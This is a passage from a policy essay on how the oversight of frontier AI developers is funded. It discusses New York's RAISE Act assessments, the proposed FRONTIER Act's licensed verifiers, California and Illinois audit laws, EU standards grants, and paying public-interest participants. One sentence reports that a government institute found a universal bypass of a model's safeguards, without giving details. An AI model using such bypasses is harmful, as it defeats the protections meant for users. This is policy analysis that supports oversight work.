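The Act does not cap the total, unlike Pennsylvania's law on its consumer advocate. But the state may recover only what it spends administering the Act, which should help the state if a developer argues that the charge is really a tax.

The penalties for not paying are less clear. After a hearing, the office may demand "an amount equal to the assessments owed". A developer that withholds $2 million will owe $4 million if this is added to the original assessment, but only the original $2 million if it is not. Either way, the ban on operating without paying is a much stronger threat. The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers.

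The office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). On 21 September Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, who had run compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Spangler gives no budget for the office, so the $6 million above is only an illustration.

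DIGIT will review incident reports, publish a yearly report starting in 2028 and recommend changes to the law. The Act neither requires it to test models nor gives it a right of access to them. Developers must explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose how far those third parties took part in assessing each new model, but they find and pay the evaluators themselves. The charge does not fund outside evaluators such as METR, or consumer groups that comment on DIGIT's rules.

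The charge avoids the main problems of client payment, because a developer can't choose the office's staff or hire a different office. Politicians have more influence, because the Act creates no separate fund and DIGIT's budget will probably still depend on the governor and the legislature. Federal opposition to state AI laws is another risk. Spangler notes that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If a court struck down the duties that DIGIT administers, DIGIT would have little left to charge for.

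### What the FRONTIER Act would pay for

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require large frontier developers to register every year with the Commerce Department and pay a fee. The fee would cover the expenses of "administering this subsection", which deals only with registration, whereas New York's charge covers the administration of its whole law. Keeping a list of a few companies, their owners and their contact details should not cost much.

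The bill provides no other money. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to write the rules, license verifiers and review their reports with whatever Congress appropriated each year. Developers would therefore pay for their own private verification, with taxpayers funding the officials who supervise the verifiers.

The bill would create three separate obligations:

| | Registration | Compliance audit | Assessment by an IVO |
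|---|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Large and very large developers | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Who owns and runs the company? | Has it followed its own safety framework? | Is the framework good enough, and does the company control its risks? |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Who receives the money | Commerce Department | An auditor the developer chooses | A licensed IVO the developer chooses |
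| Payment based on results | Not applicable | Banned | Not mentioned |

A large developer is one that has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company has to meet both conditions, so one that had spent $20 billion on a model it had not yet sold would escape all three obligations. Like the RAISE Act, the bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation, the bill would not cover those models until Congress amended it.

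Only the part of the bill about compliance audits bans payment by results and forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The part about IVOs contains neither rule. This may be an oversight, because an IVO has more opportunity than a compliance auditor to please its client. A compliance auditor compares what a company did with what it promised. An IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could differ widely on that. State and federal bank examiners also disagreed most about management, which is largely a matter of judgement.

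The Under Secretary could close the gap with a regulation that bans payment by results. The bill requires regulations on IVOs' conflicts of interest before any IVO can get a licence, and each IVO must certify that it has no conflicts as those regulations define them. But a different Under Secretary could remove that ban more easily than Congress could repeal a clause in the law.

Even with such a ban, an IVO would want its contract renewed. The bill sets no minimum term and doesn't require developers to rotate between IVOs. If five developers counted as very large, an IVO that worked for all of them at equal fees would still get 20% of its fee income from each. That is above the 10% to 15% that other industries treat as a warning sign, and an IVO with one client would depend on it for all its fee income.

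### The bill's safeguards for IVOs

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would report its sources of funding and revenue, and audit its staff and leaders for ties to the industry. But under the bill, IVOs are expected to earn their income from developers' fees. Few applicants could qualify if those fees counted as dependence, but if they didn't, an organisation could pass even if all its income came from one developer. The Under Secretary could choose something in between, such as a limit on the share of income from one client, but a strict limit would be hard to meet because there are few clients.

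The bill has stronger rules on access and reporting. A very large developer would have to give its IVO access to its systems, staff and unredacted records. METR had no such right when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules, but the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its work.

The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold or rewrite a finished report, though the bill doesn't forbid it from seeing a draft. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven more days to give its opinion of the plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary could review redactions that the attorney general, or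 a participating state's attorney general, considered too broad.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Only the Secretary could then suspend the model. Leaving that decision with an official should reduce the legal risk of giving a private company power over other companies.

An IVO would have a reason to be strict because the Under Secretary would have to revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately controlled. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out, so it would also have a reason to put problems in writing. But revocation depends on someone discovering the failure. A lenient IVO could keep its licence for years if no serious accident happened, and catastrophes are rare enough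 that this would prove very little about the quality of its work.

Lawsuits would add almost no pressure on licensed IVOs, because the bill makes them immune from claims over catastrophic risks unless a victim has clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct caused a death or serious injury. Immunity could attract more organisations to a small market, since a single catastrophe could otherwise bankrupt an evaluator. But it would also remove the kind of fear of liability that sometimes makes financial auditors resist their clients.

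The GAO would review the market every year. It would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand, examine their independence from the AI industry and recommend changes. The GAO works for Congress, so neither the developers nor the Commerce Department would control its conclusions. But the first review could come before any IVO had assessed a developer, because it would be due a year after the law passed, and developers would have at least a year after the first suitable IVO was licensed to begin their assessments.

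### California and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. The law's one sentence on payment lets an IVO accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

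The requirement to pay a reasonable market rate is unusual, and it is relevant to a problem in Gujarat, where factories paid auditors too little to cover an honest audit. The law doesn't explain how to determine a market rate when there are so few buyers and sellers. If most developers paid for superficial checks, the market rate would cover only that kind of check.

SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. The main incentive to hire one is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the system went through an audit that met a recognised standard, though this would not decide the case. SB 813 gives developers less protection than Ball's proposal, which would shield participating developers from some lawsuits. It therefore leaves injured people with more of their rights but gives developers less reason to take part.

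An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. GovBuddy's summary of that version includes fees to cover the commission's costs. The legislature dropped the commission. The final text contains no fee and appropriates no money, so the Government Operations Agency will have to find the staff itself. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a non-profit that promotes private verification, as the bill's source.

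Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may check AI systems for compliance with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors pay annual fees into a special fund, which the agency can spend only after the legislature appropriates the money. Auditors will presumably pass the cost on to their clients. A flat fee would weigh more heavily on a small non-profit than on a firm like Accenture.

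The legislature also weakened AB 1405's rules on auditors' employment. Earlier versions would have stopped auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. It also bars anyone whose financial or employment ties would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which could still exclude some former employees. But an auditor can apparently start work at the developer as soon as the audit ends, and the KPMG leak illustrates the risk of such moves.

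OpenAI supported both laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it thought California was creating its own auditing standards while national and international ones were still developing. A developer gives up little by supporting a scheme it can decline to use, though OpenAI's support doesn't show that the laws are weak.

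Illinois, unlike California, has made audits mandatory. In July Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires major frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. The law takes effect in 2027. An audit requirement guarantees demand for auditors, which a voluntary scheme can't. It also makes the choice of auditor more important, because a developer that would never have volunteered for an audit has the most reason to look for a lenient auditor.

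On 18 November, California Governor Newsom released recommendations for compulsory independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, under state standards. He had already ordered agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the legislature made assessment by an IVO compulsory but kept SB 813's payment clause, it would turn a voluntary client-pays market into a compulsory one. The legislature could instead have the state assign the IVOs and collect their fees, which would be much easier to arrange before developers and verifiers had signed long contracts.

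### Whether a federal law would end the state schemes

The FRONTIER Act had apparently not become law by 18 November, when Newsom was still criticizing the federal government for failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI. If Congress passed the act, states could no longer adopt or enforce laws imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. That would probably block Illinois's audit requirement and most of the RAISE Act, though a state could argue that the word "new" exempts duties already in force when Congress acts.

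SB 813 might survive, since it doesn't oblige developers to do anything, but a compulsory version probably wouldn't. New York's funding would suffer more, because the state would have few duties left to administer and so little to recover from developers. The federal fee that replaced its charge would pay only for registration. Participating state attorneys general could still receive reports and sue developers under the federal law, but their own states would have to cover the cost.

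### A FINRA for AI

The US Treasury has favoured a different model, a "FINRA for AI" that would report to a Treasury official (Gadinis, 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join it and pay its fees.

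If the AI body worked in the same way, it could raise far more than the FRONTIER Act's registration fee, pay salaries closer to the industry's and employ its own examiners, so a developer could not choose a lenient one. In these respects it would be closer to the PCAOB than to a market of IVOs.

FINRA regulates more than 3,000 firms, and its members elect some of its governors. An AI oversight body with five or six large members would depend far more on each of them. Elections would also let developers help choose the people who supervise their examiners. A better design would keep FINRA's compulsory fee but exclude developers from the board.

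FINRA's legal position has also weakened. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A similar body for AI would need the same kind of government review before it could stop a company from releasing a model, which would slow its response to an emergency.

### Competing verifiers or government assessors

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks a Treasury-controlled body would fail because, under *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President could dismiss the official in charge at will. He proposes that an independent board write safety standards and that private auditors check whether developers meet them.

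His model is accounting. The profession's associations founded an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001, under pressure from the SEC, they separated the board that writes the standards from the industry that paid for it. The board's members now work full-time, have no ties to accounting firms and receive their salaries from a foundation that they don't control. Since 2009 a group of government regulators has been able to veto appointments but has no other power over the board.

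This is a good design for the people who write standards, but it does less for the people who check compliance with them. The United States has had an independent accounting standards board since 1973, but that did not prevent the Enron scandal. A written standard would make a lenient AI auditor easier to catch, but only if someone else reviewed the auditor's work.

One better argument for private verifiers is that methods of testing AI go out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act would let each IVO propose its own methods, so a new organisation could try a technique that a government department had overlooked. Private bodies can also pay salaries that a legislature would refuse to fund. If one of them proved incompetent, the Under Secretary could revoke its licence while the others carried on. If a single government assessor made the same mistake about every model, there would be no other assessor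 to notice it.

These benefits depend on verifiers competing to be accurate. When the developer is the customer, verifiers may instead compete to be quick, cheap and agreeable. The rise in S&P's ratings after it began charging issuers suggests this can happen. Competition would work better if the government assigned IVOs to developers and gave more work to the IVOs whose findings proved accurate.

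Government assessors don't depend on keeping clients, and they can work with classified information, for instance about biological weapons, that a private firm may not be able to see. They can also have technical skill. Gadinis himself points out that the UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a way around its safeguards that worked universally, and published the result. This is only one case, and the institute depended on OpenAI for early access, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only private firms can do this work.

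The political objection to government assessment is serious, and it also applies to licensed private verifiers. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary appointed by the Commerce Secretary would decide which IVOs get licences, what counts as independence and when to revoke a licence. A President who wanted gentle assessments could have strict IVOs excluded without interfering with any report. Private verifiers would then face pressure from both their clients and the government.

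The FRONTIER Act contains the beginnings of a way to combine the two approaches. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. But the bill would let the Under Secretary tell the developer to "obtain" the extra assessment, so the developer might choose and pay the second checker as well as the first. The Under Secretary could also give the order directly to a licensed IVO, but the bill provides no money for that IVO's work. Congress could fix both problems by extending the registration fee to cover repeat assessments and having the Under Secretary select who does them, while developers still choose their regular IVOs.

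## Where paid public-interest participants could take part in AI regulation

Paying outsiders for useful contributions works only when an official body has a decision to make and outsiders have a right to take part before it decides. Outsiders must also see enough of the evidence to dispute it, and the body must give written reasons so that people can tell whether an outsider's work made a difference. A California rate case meets all these conditions, which is why a group can match passages in its filings to passages in the CPUC's decision.

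Few AI forums meet all of these criteria. Besides the American laws and bills, two European processes are relevant. The general-purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Technical standards serve a similar purpose, mainly for AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and education.

| Forum | Can outsiders take part? | What can they see? | Written reasons? | Are they paid? |
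|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York rules under the RAISE Act | Yes, by commenting | The proposed rule and the case for it | Yes | No |
| Federal rules under the FRONTIER Act | Yes, by commenting | The proposed rule and other comments | Yes | No |
| Verifiers' licences under the FRONTIER Act | No stated right | Not stated | Findings, but no duty to publish them | No |
| EU Code of Practice | By invitation | Successive drafts | In general terms | No scheme known |
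| European AI standards committees | Through a national or recognised European body | Working drafts | Replies to technical comments | Four bodies receive EU grants |
| Incident reports and risk assessments | Only by reporting an incident | Summaries and redacted copies | Rarely any decision to explain | No |

### Rules in New York and Washington

A New York agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, accept comments from anyone for 60 days, and explain why it rejected any significant alternatives. The RAISE Act is not yet in force, so there is little evidence of which groups will take part in DIGIT's rulemakings.

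Under the text published by the New York State Senate, DIGIT may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting regime instead of the state's if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. Whether they meet that test is a likely subject for participation, and it would suit an outside group well because comparing the two sets of requirements doesn't require confidential documents. If the group found a gap and DIGIT refused to accept the federal regime for that reason, the group's contribution would be easy to identify.

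The Act does not provide for paying commenters, though a lawyer could argue that buying good evidence is one of the administrative costs that DIGIT may charge to developers. The Greene County and FDA cases show the risk of relying on that kind of argument. Those rulings concerned federal agencies, not New York's, but the legislature could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the Act.

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create more opportunities by giving the Under Secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules. They would cover what a developer's safety framework must contain, how private verifiers get and lose licences, and which changes to a model or framework count as major. The Under Secretary would have to follow the ordinary federal rulemaking procedure, so anyone could comment, and courts generally expect an agency to answer significant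 comments. Unlike the groups that the FTC funded, commenters would not be able to question developers' witnesses.

After the first rulemaking, the Under Secretary would review the framework rules every year and the bill's size thresholds at least every two years, and would publish the reasons for each decision on the thresholds. A group that had learned the subject during the first rulemaking could use that knowledge in each review.

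The timetable favours organisations that already have staff. If officials took two months to draft the rules and then allowed 60 days for comment, an outside group would have only 60 days to respond to all three proposals. A consumer group with no AI specialist could hardly find one, raise the money and write three good submissions in that time.

### Licensing the verifiers

The public could comment on the licensing rules, but might not be able to comment on decisions about individual licences. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary would have to find that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. An outsider could dispute such specific findings, but the bill doesn't say that anyone may see an application or object to it.

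The bill calls for panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks to advise on granting and revoking licences, but it doesn't specify the panels' membership or pay. A seat for a consumer or labour expert would give the public some voice, but an adviser whom the Under Secretary picks is in a weaker position than a group with its own right to object.

The Under Secretary could let the public object to verifiers' applications without new legislation. The bill requires rules on how verifiers apply, and those rules could include publishing each application without its trade secrets, a period for objections, and a written answer to them. A group that wanted to challenge licences later would benefit from asking for these steps in the first rulemaking. Paying for the objections would be harder because the bill's only fee covers registration.

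### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office invite developers and national authorities to help draw up codes of practice. Civil society, academics and others may support the process, but the provision does not give them a right to be heard. In practice, almost 1,000 participants joined the first drafting process in autumn 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups, which produced three drafts before the final version of July 2025.

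Participants could read each draft and comment in writing. They included the Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Reporters Without Borders joined but later withdrew in protest at the draft. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, which campaigners criticised as privileged access. The Commission defended the extra contact by saying that developers would have to carry out the commitments.

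A compensation scheme like California's would fit this process badly. The chairs explained in general terms how they had used the comments, but didn't have to answer each argument. If 40 groups asked for the same safeguard and it appeared in the next draft, nobody could tell whose submission had led to it. The AI Office could make payment feasible in a future revision by publishing a table of the main proposals with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Until then, it would make more sense to give a few groups grants to follow the whole process than to pay groups for their influence on the text.

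### Standards committees and Regulation 1025/2012

European standards for AI come mostly from a joint technical committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts and cast all the votes. An outsider can join a national delegation, which may charge a fee, or wait to comment on a public draft.

Most of the experts have employers with an interest in the result. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten from civil society. EISMEA, the EU agency that manages the relevant grants, acknowledges in *The EU continues to support EU standards* (2025) that the technical experts who write standards represent the fields in which their companies work.

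The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) provides funding for European organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting. The recipients are Small Business Standards, the consumer body ANEC, the environmental group ECOS and the European Trade Union Confederation. All four can see and comment on drafts but can't vote. ANEC and the trade unions have taken part in the AI committee's work.

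In July 2025, EISMEA invited the four to apply for a total of €5,773,000. An equal split would give each about €1.4 million. The total is about 1.3 euro cents per EU resident, and it has to support work on all kinds of standards, not just AI. California's payments to utility intervenors from 2008 to 2012 were about 13 US cents per resident per year.

EISMEA's *Call for proposals to conclude a Framework Partnership Agreement* (2025) describes two kinds of grant. An operating grant contributes to an organisation's general annual budget, while an action grant pays for defined work such as legal advice, studies or attending technical meetings. An organisation may have both but can't charge the same cost to both. Neither grant depends on a committee adopting the organisation's proposals. This suits standards work, where an expert may spend three years getting one definition changed.

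The arrangement also has weaknesses. A framework agreement makes an organisation eligible for grants but doesn't entitle it to any, so its funding is less secure than it would be under a statutory levy. The Commission both requests the AI standards and controls the grants. One of the four recipients represents businesses, although small ones. The money also comes from taxpayers, and grants to campaign groups have become politically contentious in Brussels. Critics of these grants want clearer information on who gets how much and why.

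The eligibility rules protect the existing recipients too. The small-business body must have a mandate from organisations in at least two-thirds of member states (18 of the 27), and the consumer, environmental and labour bodies face similar tests. These tests stop an organisation that exists mainly on paper from claiming to speak for Europe, but they would also exclude a new group with excellent AI experts and members in ten countries. None of the four categories covers digital-rights or anti-discrimination groups, even though AI standards have to deal with biased data. In 2025 EISMEA noted that the Commission was evaluating the Regulation and might propose changes, so a fifth category is conceivable.

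### What outsiders can't contest

Much of the new AI oversight consists of reports that only officials may read in full. In New York, the public can report a safety incident, but DIGIT has to review only developers' reports. Those reports, and developers' assessments of the risks from using their models internally, are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. DIGIT's yearly report will give only anonymised totals for incidents. The Act also creates no right for private parties to sue over violations.

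The FRONTIER Act would do much the same. Verifiers' assessments would be exempt from federal freedom-of-information requests, and the public would see a summary and a redacted copy. If a verifier judged a developer's safeguards against bioweapons adequate but the reasoning was redacted, an outside biologist could voice suspicion but couldn't identify which step was wrong. She would also have no later decision to influence unless officials chose to act on the report.

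Only officials could formally dispute a redaction, but a group might persuade a participating state attorney general to request a review, for example by showing that the developer had already published the redacted figure elsewhere. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide. If the bill let the group claim its costs when such a review succeeded, the group's contribution would be unusually easy to prove.

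The Commerce Secretary would have a real decision to make about whether to suspend a dangerous model, but the bill gives hearing rights only to the developer. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to rule. Outsiders could read the final order after the Secretary published it. Including them in an emergency hearing might delay an urgent decision, so the better time for them to take part would be the renewal of a final order, which would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Ninety days is long enough to hear from people who think the order should end or continue.

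### Britain's missing decisions

Britain has even less for a paid participant to join, because it has no law on frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of legal powers to access models, check developers' claims independently and stop a release. None of the ten concerns who should pay for oversight, and the report's summary mentions neither an industry levy nor payment for outside participants.

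A House of Commons committee opened its inquiry into AI security risks in October with three panels (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee heard first from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally from the AI Security Institute and senior officials. There was no panel for consumer groups or trade unions. Paying intervenors would make little sense at such an inquiry anyway, because it ends in recommendations rather than a binding decision.

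In May 2024, LBC's *AI regulators in UK are ‘under-resourced’, warns science committee chairman* (2024) reported that the Commons science committee considered the £10 million the government had given regulators for AI work "clearly insufficient". The committee said the next government should consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry. The levy could supplement or replace Treasury money for regulators, according to the proposal as quoted by Tech Monitor. It would not have paid outsiders to question the regulators. If Britain now gives a regulator the power to stop a release, the same law could specify who may object and who pays their costs.

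### A claim over a verifier's licence

Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with two additions, a period for objecting to licences and a payment clause like California's. Dogwood, an invented verifier, applies for a licence, and a consumer group asks the Under Secretary to refuse it. The group argues that:

- Dogwood is not independent, because 60% of its income comes from Alder, the largest developer in the earlier example.
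- Its test of whether a model can help make biological weapons uses published questions, which the model may have memorised in training.
- It employs too few cybersecurity experts.

The Under Secretary grants the licence on condition that Dogwood writes new test questions and keeps them secret, and cites the group's analysis on this point. The Under Secretary rejects the argument about income because the regulations don't limit how much of a verifier's income can come from one client, and the argument about staff because the bill lets verifiers subcontract specialised work.

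The group failed to block the licence, but it can still claim compensation. It gave notice at the start, and each member's stake in the licence is tiny compared with the $106,000 the group spent. The decision adopted one of its recommendations, which is enough to show a substantial contribution. The remaining question is how much of the group's work deserves payment.

The group paid its lawyer $400 an hour and its technical expert $300. The lawyer spent 50 hours on the test questions and the expert spent 100, but the agency removes ten of the expert's hours because they repeated work by the agency's own staff. The lawyer spent 60 hours on Dogwood's income, and the expert spent 40 on its cybersecurity staff. The lawyer spent another 50 hours on work that served all three arguments, such as reading the application. The agency divides those 50 hours in proportion to the hours the group spent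 on each argument.

| Work | Claimed | Award for the adopted argument only | Award if the income argument also helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | $50,000 | $47,000 | $47,000 |
| Dogwood's income | $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| Cybersecurity staff | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Shared work | $20,000 | $12,000 | $16,800 |
| Total | $106,000 | $59,000 | $87,800 |

The last column would apply if, for example, the argument about income had led the Under Secretary to examine Dogwood's contract with Alder before rejecting the argument. The CPUC has paid for losing arguments that improved its deliberations. Canada's CRTC considers whether a group helped it understand the issues, so it might pay for all three arguments, which would come to $103,000 after removing the duplicated hours.

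Charging the award to Dogwood would be a mistake, because a small non-profit verifier might not apply if a successful application could cost it $59,000 in an opponent's fees. Developers could instead share the bill in proportion to their revenue, with Alder paying $41,300, Birch $11,800 and Cedar $5,900. Congress would have to widen the registration fee to allow this.

The scheme would also need to guard against companies acting through supposed public-interest groups. A rival verifier could finance a "consumer group" to attack Dogwood, or a developer could do so because Dogwood was too strict. Claimants should have to disclose who funds them, and groups that depend on developers or verifiers should not qualify. Someone outside the licensing office should decide the award, since the Under Secretary might resent a group that had exposed a weak application.

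### Money before the decision

Even a successful claim could leave the group in financial trouble. If it borrowed the $106,000 at 9.5% simple interest and waited 30 months, as in the earlier California example, it would owe $25,175 in interest. After paying that from an award of $59,000, it would have $33,825 left towards its original costs.

An advance grant would help, but someone has to choose the recipients before they have contributed anything. That choice left the FTC's programme open to the charge that officials were funding their allies. A compromise would be to give a modest starting grant to every group that met simple published conditions, and to pay the rest of the compensation after the decision. A grant of $30,000 would have covered the expert's 100 hours on Dogwood's test, the part of the group's work that changed the licence. If too many groups applied, a board outside the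 agency could choose among them or draw lots.

Michigan's method would provide more. If the agency approved a budget of $106,000 and reimbursed 85% of it as the work proceeded, the group would receive $90,100 before the decision and have to finance only $15,900 itself. The agency would have to accept that some of this money would pay for arguments it rejected, because demanding repayment from every group that lost would deter the small groups the advance was meant to help.

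A payment system that needed new regulations would come too late for the FRONTIER Act's first rules. The Under Secretary would have to finish the main rules within 180 days, when the rules for paying commenters would probably still be in draft. So Congress would need to write the basic conditions for payment and a starting sum into the bill.

### Access to confidential evidence

Funding alone would not give public-interest participants access to documents that the law keeps secret. American courts usually handle trade secrets with a protective order, which lets named lawyers and experts read confidential material if they promise not to pass it on. The FRONTIER Act has a similar arrangement for the auditors who check whether developers follow their own frameworks. They would see unredacted records, but the developer could make them read the records on its premises and restrict their notes.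 An expert working for a consumer group could follow the same rules when reviewing part of a licence application.

Participants would need a security clearance to see classified information, such as details of a possible biological weapon. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hearing rules are a precedent. They let a party's representatives see classified evidence if they have clearance and need it for the case, though the commission can't pay intervenors. In some British immigration and terrorism cases, a cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it. After that, the advocate generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission.

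Getting a security clearance often takes months, and few community groups employ anyone who has one. A small pool of cleared experts, paid from the same fund and available to any group that qualified, would be cheaper than clearing new people for every case. But the government decides who gets a clearance and can withdraw it, so officials could keep out a troublesome critic without ruling on the criticism. A refusal should therefore be open to appeal, and the group, rather than the agency, should choose the replacement.

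Secrecy also weakens the safeguard behind tripartism, which relies on ordinary members seeing what their representative agreed to. A cleared expert who accepts a poor compromise can say the reasons are classified, and a rival has no way to check. METR's statement on the Hugging Face report suggests a partial remedy. Each cleared expert could publish a short note on whether the secret evidence supported the agency's public reasons and whether the public version left out anything important. Officials could check the note for secrets but should not be able to change its conclusion.
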